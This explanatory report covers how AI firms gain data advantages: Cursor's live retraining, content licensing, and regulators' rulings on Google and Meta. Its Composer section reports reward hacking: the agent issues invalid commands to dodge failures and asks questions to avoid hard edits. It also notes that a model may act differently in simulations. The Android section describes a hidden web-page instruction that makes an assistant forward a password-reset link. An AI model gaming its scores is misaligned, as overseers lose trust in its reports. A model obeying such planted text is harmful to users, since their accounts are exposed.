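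Import tools make it easier to switch assistants. Gemini accepts chats from other AI platforms and saves them with the user's other activity, which Google may use for training while the Keep Activity setting is on. A person who moves chats from ChatGPT to Gemini can give Google a record of how they reacted to OpenAI's answers.

The EU's GDPR gives people a right to take personal data they have given one company and pass it to another. The right covers typed prompts and uploaded files more clearly than the conclusions an assistant has drawn about someone. Brcic wants the law to cover the assistant's whole memory. Even then, a chat history would leave out much of what an assistant can use. Gemini, for example, can draw on a person's Google search and YouTube history if they connect those services.

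Such a rule also would not transfer the reward models and other improvements that a company has built from everyone's feedback. A new competitor would receive chats only from people who had already decided to try it.

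## Coding assistants: retraining on accepted and rejected edits

Programmers who use an AI coding assistant show whether it helped by keeping or rejecting the code it suggests, while chatbot users rarely give such a clear signal. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that a San Francisco start-up launched in 2023, has published unusual detail on how it trains its models on these decisions. In August 2026 the rocket and satellite company SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion, after telling investors it expected the data to improve its own AI models.

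### Why reactions to code are easy to read

A computer can check code by running it, which it cannot do with a letter to a landlord. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that splits a restaurant bill. The assistant can run the function to see whether it crashes, and run tests that compare the result with a known answer, such as £20 each when three people share £60. The programmer then keeps, changes or deletes the function.

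These signals can still mislead. Tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, and people accept code with bugs they haven't noticed. They also delete good code when their plans change. Checking later whether the code is still there helps with hidden bugs, since programmers tend to remove faulty code once they find it. GitHub, which makes the rival assistant Copilot, measures how often programmers accept a suggestion and how many of the suggested characters they keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted and retained characters by 20%.

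A company can also create training tasks without any users, because software can test the model's code. It can take a working program with thorough tests, delete one feature and reward a model for rebuilding it so that the tests pass. Cursor greatly increased its use of these artificial tasks in 2026. They teach a model to write working code, but don't teach it which of two working versions a programmer would prefer.

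### How Tab learns when to stay silent

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next action each time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. They call the method online reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own live use.

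Cursor sends the current version of Tab to its users and records which suggestions they accept. It scores the model's actions, adjusts the model to score higher, releases the new version and starts again. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so a round covered roughly 25 to 33 million of them.

The score has to discourage bad suggestions without silencing the model altogether. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the average score for showing a suggestion is

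0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is more than 25%, so a model trained to maximise its score will otherwise show nothing. The table applies the formula to three situations with invented probabilities.

| What the programmer has just done | Chance of acceptance | Average score if shown | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed a variable in four of five places | 90% | +0.65 | Show |
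| Typed the first half of a common loop | 40% | +0.15 | Show |
| Opened an empty file | 5% | −0.20 | Stay silent |

Cursor could raise the threshold to 40% by changing the two scores to 0.6 and −0.4. Its real formula also accounts for how long a suggestion is and whether it leads to edits elsewhere in the code.

Copilot handled the same problem in 2022 with a separate, much simpler model. The model calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to avoid bad suggestions, so the decision about whether to suggest something can use what the larger model has learned about code.

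The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose the old version made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and they would accept about 303. Programmers therefore got about as many useful suggestions as before but fewer unwanted ones, about 210 fewer in this example. Cursor compared the new version only with its predecessor, not with one trained on fewer requests, so the result does not show how much the company's size mattered.

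### Why old records lose their value

Tab's training method works only if the suggestions come from the version of the model that Cursor is training. After each update, the existing records come from an older version, so Cursor has to collect new ones. In the earlier model of error and data, this means nearly the whole stock of data goes out of date every two hours.

A rival could not continue this loop even with Cursor's latest records, because they show how programmers react to Cursor's model rather than to the rival's. An order to share data, like those against Google, would therefore help less here than in search, where a click on a web page is informative whichever engine showed it. The rival could still train its model on the code programmers ended up writing, which can serve as examples for any model.

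A smaller company with its own users can run the same loop, but its updates will be noisier or less frequent. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a rival with 1% of Cursor's requests would get updates about ten times as noisy if it retrained as often. Alternatively, it could wait about a week to collect as many requests as Cursor gets in one round. Even waiting is impractical for a very small project. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source project's attempt to reproduce Cursor's method. The project had too few real users, so it used another AI model to judge the suggestions.

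### Training the Composer agent on live use

Composer is Cursor's agent, a model that carries out longer jobs, such as tracing a bug through several files, changing the code and running the program. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended the Tab method to Composer by March 2026. Each round uses billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The process takes about five hours, including fixed tests to check that the new version has not become worse at something.

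Cursor gave some users the retrained version of Composer 1.5 and compared the results. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and got responses 10.3% faster. Edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, so if 80 of every 100 had survived before, about 82 would survive now. That gain is small, and without a margin of error it is hard to know how reliable it is. Small gains could add up if Cursor can repeat them several times a day, but the company has not shown how soon returns diminish.

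The training also led to reward hacking, as Meta's training on heart reactions did. Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands in a fixed format. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid command, so an invalid command could never earn a bad score. Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid commands as failures.

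In another case, part of Composer's score depended on the edits it made. A risky edit could lower the score, while asking the user a question did not lower it. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making difficult edits, and the share of responses that contained an edit began to fall. Cursor noticed the drop and changed the scoring formula.

Jackson and colleagues argue that tricks like these are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people complain when the work doesn't get done. That is true of tricks that annoy people, but real users may be no better than a simulation at catching an agent that hides a fault in code nobody reads. Users also liked the flattering version of ChatGPT at first.

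Most of the training for models like Composer still takes place on simulated computers. Federico Cassano, a Cursor researcher, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the simulations have to resemble a user's machine as closely as possible, because a model can sometimes tell them apart and behave differently. Jackson and colleagues think the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. A company without users can therefore reproduce a large part of Cursor's training, but it has to guess how programmers will react.

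This advantage may change as agents take on longer jobs. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. An agent that works alone for several hours will get fewer responses, though each will concern a finished piece of work, so Cursor would need more users to collect the same number in a day. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would add within-user learning and make it harder for customers to leave.

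### What SpaceX and Cursor each lacked

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor based Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that Composer 2.5 rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price. Cursor therefore competed with leading models without paying for the first stage of training itself. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of Composer's quality came from live use, because Cursor also trained it on many more artificial tasks.

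Cursor had users but not enough computing power. According to Oninvest, it had relied on its competitors Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for that. SpaceX had gained some of the world's largest data centres when it acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026, but few businesses used xAI's Grok models.

SpaceX and Cursor made an agreement in April. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors, says that SpaceX would supply computing power and work with Cursor to improve Grok. SpaceX expected to benefit from Cursor's records of programmers' prompts, repeated attempts and design decisions. It could buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, but would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees if it declined. SpaceX chose to buy, and Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) reports that the deal took effect on 14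 August.

The price also covered a popular product, its customers and its engineers, so it does not show what the data alone was worth to SpaceX. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, emphasised the engineers' skill and called the deal an admission that xAI was well behind. Musk has said that new versions of Grok improved after training on a "large amount" of Cursor's data, but he had an incentive to justify the purchase. The agreement is better evidence that data and compute are worth more together, because each company gave up a lot to get what the other had.

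### When a model supplier cuts off a coding tool

Cursor and similar editors also offer models from other companies, which can withdraw them when a competitor is about to own the editor. Anthropic did this to Windsurf, another AI code editor, in June 2025, after press reports that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic gave less than five days' notice before cutting off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers.

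OpenAI's purchase fell through the next month. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues in a deal worth about $2.4 billion, which included a licence to Windsurf's technology. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought the rest of the company, including its editor and customers, and Claude returned to the editor. Prüfer and Schottmüller had argued that a firm cannot get a rival's user data by hiring its programmers. Google got Windsurf's leading engineers, but Cognition got the product and, with it, the daily reactions of Windsurf's users.

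OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models. This rules out unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026) that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. OpenAI planned to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, using a clause that let it cancel the contract after a change of owner.

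Such terms are hard to apply to records of edits. Suppose an OpenAI model writes ten lines of code and the programmer deletes three of them. The record contains both OpenAI's output and the programmer's judgement of it. SpaceX could use many such judgements to find tasks that OpenAI's model does badly, then improve Grok on those tasks without copying any code that OpenAI's model wrote.

OpenAI extended its November deadline, then reversed its decision on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a new agreement keeps the models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The agreement strengthens protections on the use of the models and their outputs. It is unclear whether SpaceX may train Grok on programmers' reactions to OpenAI's code.

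PitchBook had expected SpaceX's ownership to end Cursor's neutrality between models. Without OpenAI's models, Cursor would have been less useful to many programmers, and OpenAI would have lost a way to reach them. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) says the new deal will bring OpenAI's Astra models to more developers and businesses.

### How merger review could treat usage data

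The takeover needed regulatory approval, according to Benzinga's *SpaceX To Buy AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026), and it closed about two months after the companies signed the merger agreement. It is unconfirmed whether any regulator examined what SpaceX could do with Cursor's data. US agencies usually don't publish their reasons for allowing a merger.

Two European decisions on other products suggest how a regulator might approach the question. In 2018 the European Commission approved Apple's purchase of Shazam, an app that identifies songs. The Commission had examined whether Apple could use Shazam's data to find customers of rival music services such as Spotify and persuade them to switch. It concluded that the data would add little to what Apple could already do, and that competitors could get similar data elsewhere.

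In 2020, the Commission was more concerned about Google's purchase of Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, because health data could have strengthened Google's already powerful position in online advertising. It approved the deal after Google promised to keep the data out of its advertising business for at least ten years.

The concern about Fitbit depended on the buyer's existing strength. SpaceX was behind in coding models, so Cursor's data could help it catch up and make the market more competitive. A purchase by OpenAI or Anthropic would be harder to defend on this ground, since both already learn from their own popular coding assistants. Those assistants and Copilot also make it hard to argue that Cursor's data has no substitute. That argument is stronger for a new company with no coding product or users.

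The concern about Shazam fits SpaceX better, because SpaceX can now observe how programmers respond to its competitors' models. A regulator could require the company to keep those records away from the engineers who train Grok, much as Google had to separate Fitbit's data. Such a rule has to come early, because engineers cannot easily remove what a model has learned from the records. SpaceX and Cursor had worked together since April, and they released Grok 4.6 two days before the takeover closed. Cursor (2026) called the model an early look at what the two could build together.

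Regulators may also find it hard to review deals like Google's with Windsurf, in which the buyer hires staff and takes a licence without buying the company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it could review a similar deal between Microsoft and the AI start-up Inflection, and then cleared it.

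## Reddit, X and news sites: selling or closing access to fresh writing

AI companies can learn from forum posts and news reports even if the writers have never used their products, whereas Cursor can learn from programmers' edits only because they use its editor. For years AI companies collected such posts and reports from the open web without paying. Many website owners now charge for access or refuse it. Refusing Google is harder, because it gathers pages for its AI answers with the same crawler it uses for search, which brings those websites readers.

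### Training on writing and looking it up

AI companies train models on new writing, and their products look up current pages to ground their answers to users' questions.

Suppose a phone update drains batteries, and over two days owners work out a fix on Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion forums. A model trained before the update contains nothing about the fault, but a chatbot that can search Reddit can pass on the fix the same evening, along with a later comment warning that the fix deletes saved passwords.

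A developer can keep training new models on one copy of that discussion for years, but the copy won't cover a different fault caused by next month's update. A company that wants current answers therefore has to keep paying for access, and the website can raise its price at each renewal or stop selling.

An AI company can also get feedback data when its chatbot looks up a page. If the phone owner replies that the fix didn't work, the reply goes to the AI company, not to the forum where people worked out the fix.

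### Reddit's licences

Reddit used to let outside programs read its posts in bulk for free through its API. In 2023 it began charging heavy users of the API, and it later sold licences to Google and OpenAI. Radsch puts each deal at $60 million, for a regular supply of new posts from Reddit's 50 million users. Press reports at the time said Google would pay the $60 million yearly, or $1.20 per user per year.

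The licences were part of wider business deals in which Reddit committed to using Google's Vertex AI cloud service and OpenAI became a Reddit advertising partner. They also reduced the risk that Reddit would sue Google or OpenAI, and Radsch argues that AI licences are often used to keep disputes over data out of court. The $60 million is therefore a poor measure of how much the posts improve a model.

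Their licences give both buyers an advantage over companies that can't afford one, but not over each other. The price is small for the largest AI firms (SpaceX paid a thousand times as much for Cursor), but it could be more than a new search company has raised in total.

### Reddit's lawsuits over scraping

Anyone can read most Reddit posts without an account, so Reddit can charge for them only if it can stop companies from scraping them (copying them automatically). Reddit can't easily use copyright to do this, because the users who write the posts own the copyright.

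Reddit is suing Anthropic under California law rather than copyright law. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) describes five claims, including breach of contract and interference with Reddit's servers. Anthropic argued that the dispute was about copying and belonged in federal court under the Copyright Act. On 28 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to a state court in San Francisco. She accepted that copyright covers material like Reddit's, but found that each claim involved more than copying, such as breaking the site's rules on access or interfering with its privacy promises to users.

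This choice of court could affect the result. AI companies have defended training on books as fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but fair use is no defence to breach of contract. If Reddit wins, a website could set conditions of access that control how AI companies use writing the site doesn't own.

Thompson's order treats Anthropic as bound by Reddit's user agreement, but it is based on Reddit's allegations, including that bots visited the site 100,000 times. Anthropic has not yet had to answer those allegations on the merits. At a hearing, its lawyer agreed that the agreement allows bots onto the site but forbids scraping, but described Reddit's contract theory as "an allegation of a bargain".

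Reddit filed another suit in October 2025, over alleged indirect copying of its posts. SerpApi copies Google's results pages and sells the contents to other companies, including the AI search firm Perplexity. Reddit says both companies obtained its posts this way, without visiting Reddit. The suit relies on a US law against bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted work.

A federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the suit on 31 July 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. In November, Perplexity gave up trying to hire a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

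Google also sued SerpApi, with less success. A California federal judge dismissed its complaint in July 2026, though Google may file a new one. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that the complaint failed because Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system worked with the authority of the copyright owners of the results. Reddit could face a similar difficulty, since it doesn't own its users' posts either.

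Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt makes that objection, and adds that SerpApi was scraping Google rather than Reddit. He had already attacked the suit in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025). He compares such restrictions to toll booths on the open web, and says they lock out everyone else along with the AI companies they mainly target. A victory for Reddit would protect its licence income but also close a cheap source of recent posts to companies that cannot pay what Google and OpenAI pay.

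### Why X keeps its posts for Grok

The social network X, formerly Twitter, supplied users' posts to xAI, which used them to train its Grok models. X then barred other companies from training or fine-tuning models on its users' posts, and limited access to its API. In 2025 xAI bought X, so the posts and the models now have the same owner.

Reddit doesn't sell a leading AI model, so another licence brings in money at little cost. Every licence X's owner sold would help a competitor to Grok, and it may earn more by keeping the posts to itself. Reddit would probably be in the same position if an AI company bought it. Whether other firms can buy a stream of writing therefore depends partly on whether its owner competes with them.

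Google has a similar reason to restrict access to YouTube, where users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. Google trains its AI models on these videos, but Radsch reports that Google has told other companies they would break YouTube's terms by doing the same.

Exclusive access to posts on X has not been enough to put xAI ahead, and its owner, SpaceX, still wanted Cursor's data to improve Grok. The posts may help Grok a great deal with questions about breaking news, but they contain little that would teach it to repair software, a skill many businesses want from an AI model.

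### One crawler for search and AI answers

Google doesn't need a licence to collect most news articles. Its main crawler, Googlebot, fetches them for the search index. Google also uses them in AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and AI Mode (its conversational search feature). A publisher can block Googlebot, but then its new pages won't appear in ordinary search results either.

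OpenAI and Anthropic let websites block the crawlers that gather their training data, as CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) notes. A newspaper can therefore block OpenAI's training crawler until the company agrees to pay, without losing readers from Google. It cannot put the same pressure on Google, because it relies on search for readers. Impress and the Independent Media Association, which represent smaller UK publishers, say some of these publishers get up to 90% of their traffic from search.

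Googlebot made about 50% of all visits by web crawlers in May 2025, according to a Thunderbit figure cited in the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Thunderbit sells scraping software, so it benefits when companies see web data as valuable. Google's image crawler made 3.3% of visits and its other crawlers 4.3%. These figures show how much Google collects, but not how much of it ends up in AI answers.

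Google has long offered publishers a setting called Google-Extended, which keeps pages out of its AI products outside search, such as the Gemini chatbot. The setting did not affect AI Overviews, but in June 2026 Google announced an opt-out that covers them.

| What the publisher does | Ordinary search results | AI answers in search | Gemini chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks Googlebot | Out | Out | Out |
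| Uses only Google-Extended | In | In | Out |
| Uses only the new opt-out | In | Out | In |

Publishers want such an opt-out because readers may not visit their sites after reading a summary. The US research organisation Pew found that people clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI Overview appeared and 15% when it did not, according to 陳 (2026), in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*. They clicked a source inside the summary only 1% of the time. At those rates, 1,000 searches would lead to 150 website visits without a summary and at most 90 with one.

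The summaries probably did not cause the whole difference. Google may show them more often for simple questions, such as how long to boil an egg, which people can often answer from the results page even without a summary.

### The UK's rules for Google

In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for Google without first proving that the company broke the law. On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI answers without any penalty in ordinary search rankings. Judge Mehta had declined to order similar controls in the US case.

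The UK controls cover grounding and training, including fine-tuning (adjusting a trained model for a particular job). Publishers can apply them to a whole section of a site or a single page. Google must also credit its sources with clear links and tell publishers how often people see and click their material in AI answers. It has nine months to comply, but the CMA expects publishers to get important parts of the controls well before then. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google said it would offer the controls worldwide.

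The order works better for future articles than for past ones, because Google does not have to remove writing that a model has already learned from. Google cannot pay another firm to crawl a site that has opted out, but it can still use open-source datasets that contain the site's pages. Publishers fear that this will let Google ignore their choice. The exception is more useful for training than for looking up news, because these datasets will rarely contain the day's articles.

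Opting out may also hurt a publisher more than it hurts Google. Suppose 20 news sites report the same interest-rate decision. If one opts out, Google can summarise the other 19, and the site that opted out loses its place in the most prominent part of the page. A specialist site with the only reliable test of a new hearing aid has more bargaining power. Page-level control helps because a newspaper could withhold its product tests and leave its interest-rate reports available.

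Many publishers wanted a separate choice for each use, so that they could appear in AI answers but refuse training. Google called this free-riding, because publishers would keep the traffic from products while withholding the training material those products depend on. The CMA decided that separate controls within search would add too much complexity, and saw no evidence that splitting Google-Extended was necessary. Publishers are therefore less able to sell one use and refuse another.

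Publishers also asked for separate Google crawlers for search and AI. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, said this would give publishers direct control and show them in real time who was collecting their articles and why. With a single crawler, they must trust Google to respect their settings. The CMA rejected this as too expensive, because Google would have to crawl the whole web twice, and the small extra load on each website would add up across Google's index. Some publishers replied that Google already runs several crawlers, but the CMA pointed out that the others are much smaller than Googlebot.

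Google complained that the rules could restrict it more than its closest AI rivals. The ICLE also warned that Google would need publishers' consent to look up their pages, while other AI developers would only have to follow copyright law. But those developers do not control the search engine that publishers depend on. The opt-out mostly gives publishers a choice over Google's AI that they already had over OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers.

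The CMA has not required Google to pay. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (January 2026), it planned to wait 12 months before deciding on fair payment terms, a delay that Impress and the Independent Media Association called "dangerous". The CMA now says it may act sooner if needed. The law firm Steptoe argues in *The Tiger Awakes* that the lack of a payment mechanism limits the order's practical effect. The Knight Georgetown Institute, in *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026), judged the CMA's whole package of search rules unlikely to attract new search engines, but supported the publisher rules as a way to limit the harm from Google's power.

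### The EU investigation

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025, separate from the order to share search data. It is examining how Google uses publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and how it uses YouTube creators' videos to train AI. The investigation could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

The new opt-out may answer part of the Commission's concern, but only if publishers can use it without too much harm to their business. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they planned to opt out and what would persuade them to do so. The Commission also asked about Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. A publisher that refuses now gives up more, because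 it can no longer easily accept a short summary with links while rejecting the conversational version.

Five French groups representing magazines, news sites and other online businesses added a complaint on 29 October. They are sending the Commission evidence gathered since the features reached France in July, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). Their public statement gives no traffic figures, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much the French launch has hurt them. The investigation was still open at the end of October.

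### Who can afford fresh writing

Radsch argues that licences strengthen the largest AI firms, which can pay for many sources and combine them with data from their own users. If ten websites each charged $60 million, a company would need $600 million for licences alone. Google can avoid much of this cost because publishers let its crawler, Googlebot, access their sites to get search traffic. Stricter rules against scraping could therefore widen Google's lead unless they also limit how Google may use its crawler.

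Publishers reply that somebody has to pay for the reporting. If readers stop at the summary, newspapers lose the advertising and subscription income that pays their journalists, and AI systems will eventually have fewer new articles to look up. The CMA expects its rules to help keep good writing on the web and considers the benefits "potentially very large", though it says they are hard to measure precisely.

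This argument is stronger for news than for Reddit, whose users write for free. Licence fees help fund the site, but they don't pay the person who found the battery fix. That person may stop posting once nobody visits the forum, even if Reddit's licence income keeps rising.

Smaller payments could let new AI companies buy access as well. In 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing pay-per-crawl. A website sets a price for each page, and an AI crawler must pay or receive an error message. At a hypothetical price of $0.002 a page, a start-up needing 100,000 pages a month would pay $200, while one needing 100 million would pay $200,000. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in such markets and was among the firms that told the CMA finer controls would help publishers negotiate.

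Pay-per-crawl has little effect on Google, since a publisher that charges Googlebot risks losing its search traffic. Google may also weaken the market by reselling access to publishers' pages, because an AI company that buys pages from Google has less reason to pay the publishers. DMG Media objects that Google can sell this access to other AI companies through its search services, and wants the CMA to stop it.

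Governments could instead set the terms by law. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, in return for royalties paid to a central body. Writers and publishers would be unable to refuse. The committee favoured basing royalties on a developer's revenue, so a start-up with few sales would owe little. Whether India has adopted the plan is unconfirmed.

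A compulsory licence would let small developers train on the same writing as large ones and would pay writers who have no power to negotiate. It would also remove the publishers' right to refuse, and someone would have to divide the money among millions of works. A low rate would do little to support reporting, while a high one would make AI products more expensive.

In their response to the CMA, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen also called for mandatory licensing, because they expected the opt-out to fail. They pointed to the EU's copyright directive, which gave publishers the right to refuse or to demand a fee. They thought Google's bargaining power undermined that right.

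India's proposal deals with permission to train, but AI companies also need access to new posts. It would not require Reddit to keep its API open or to deliver a new post within minutes. A small chatbot maker could lawfully train on last year's discussions but still be unable to look up a battery fix posted tonight.

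## WhatsApp, Android and default settings: who may reach users

A chatbot maker can buy fresh writing, but it gets feedback only from people who use its own chatbot. Many people would use a chatbot through a phone's built-in controls, a messaging app or a browser, and a few companies control these. Google makes the Android operating system and Meta owns WhatsApp, and both have their own assistants. If either company refuses a competitor access, the competitor loses users and what it could have learned from them.

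Suppose a small assistant gives a million responses a day, 80% of them in WhatsApp. If it lost access to WhatsApp, it would need 500 days instead of 100 to collect as many heart reactions as Meta used in its test.

### Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. An airline, for example, can use it to answer questions about luggage. Chatbot makers used it to offer their assistants as contacts, so people could message ChatGPT without installing another app.

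On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp. Pinsent Masons' *Messaging platform faces EU antitrust scrutiny over AI restrictions* explains that the ban applies only when AI is the main service, so an airline could keep a chatbot that answers questions about luggage. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, names ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller assistants Luzia and Poke among the services that had been there before, and Thurrott's *EU Commission Orders Meta to Restore Free Access to Rival AI Chatbots* adds Microsoft's Copilot.

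Meta said it had built the interface for businesses that serve customers, not for distributing chatbots, and that chatbots put an unplanned load on its systems. The difference in load is plausible, since a passenger with a lost suitcase sends a few messages and a chatbot user may send dozens a day. But Meta could have limited the number of messages or charged for the extra load instead of banning a whole kind of service.

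On 4 March 2026, Meta let the chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Ribera, who heads EU competition policy, called the fee too high for competitors to sustain but gave no figures. Any charge per message costs a chatbot maker more than it costs an airline, because chatbot users get more messages. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents a reply, an airline would pay 15 cents to send three answers about a suitcase. A chatbot maker would pay about €30 a month for a user who gets 20 replies a day, and that user may be paying nothing for the service.

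### The Italian and EU orders

Italy's competition authority acted first. In December 2025, it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while it investigated. Its reasoning dealt directly with data. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* quotes the authority on "unrepeatable" opportunities to train AI models and Meta's "exclusive" access to an "enormous" user base.

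The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area, and later took over the Italian one. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

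Interim measures are temporary orders that a regulator makes before it has proved its case. The Commission had used them only once before under its current powers, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. To impose them, it had to show an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious harm that a later ruling could not repair. Ribera argued that the market might already have tipped by the end of a full investigation.

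Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* points out that the Commission's task was easier because Meta had withdrawn access it used to give. A company that has never opened its service usually has to do so only if rivals cannot compete without it. Steptoe also says the Commission relied on ordinary competition law because the DMA, which can require WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services, has no duty that clearly covers chatbots.

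Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The company complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get a paid business product for free. The complaint has some force, because the order treats OpenAI and a start-up alike. If most people on WhatsApp choose ChatGPT, the order will add to OpenAI's collection of chatbot conversations, already the largest, as well as helping Luzia and Poke. But limiting the order to small firms would have left users without the assistant many of them prefer.

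The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments about technical pressure and the fee, and its claim that competitors did not need WhatsApp. An appeal could still succeed. In 2001 an EU court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health within months, and the Commission later withdrew them. In July 2026, Steptoe noted that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access. As of early December, there is still no confirmation of that or of the appeal's progress.

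### What Google must open on Android

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. They can install ChatGPT or Claude, but Google gives its own assistant, Gemini, abilities on the phone that it largely withholds from the others. On 16 July 2026, the day of its search-data decision, the Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services free of charge. It also barred Google from requiring an assistant to be the phone's default before giving it access.

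One feature is the wake phrase, such as "Hey Google". Listening for it with the main processor would quickly drain the battery, so a low-power chip listens and wakes the assistant when it detects the phrase. Other assistants will be able to use this chip for their own phrases, even when the screen is off. Someone cooking could then ask Claude to convert cups to grams without touching the phone.

Screen automation lets an assistant operate other apps by imitating a person's taps. In the European Commission's example, a user asks an assistant to order everything on a shopping list. The assistant opens the list in a hidden window, reads it, and orders each item in the supermarket's app while the user does something else.

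A third feature, context-aware intelligence, lets an assistant make suggestions before the user asks. If a user's partner sends a message asking for a flight number, the assistant can find it in an email and offer it as a reply. The user taps the suggestion or ignores it, which gives the assistant's maker much the same signal that Cursor gets when a programmer accepts or rejects a suggested edit. A company whose assistant only answers typed questions does not get this signal.

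Google must open most of the features in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. It has until Android 19, a year later, to let several assistants listen for different wake phrases at once. Google has challenged the decision at the EU's General Court (Case T-639/26, according to Digital Policy Alert).

### Google's security objection

An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps can do a lot of harm if it is malicious or if someone tricks it. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions to open the user's email and forward a password-reset link. Gemini faces this risk too, so the dispute is about who should check the other assistants.

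Google argues in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that phone makers already help vet assistants that get deep access, and that the decision gives outside apps sensitive permissions without this safeguard. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Google's heads of Android security, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), object to giving such access to AI agents that users download themselves. Google benefits if Gemini keeps its advantages, but some independent commentators are worried too. *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, says the plan for several assistants to listen at once "seems like madness".

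The Commission responds that users must consent to each kind of access, that EU privacy and security law still applies, and that Google may require certification for five of the features, including screen automation and context-aware intelligence. Wake phrases and live input from the microphone, camera and screen are not among the five, so their main protection is the user's consent, which people may give without much thought.

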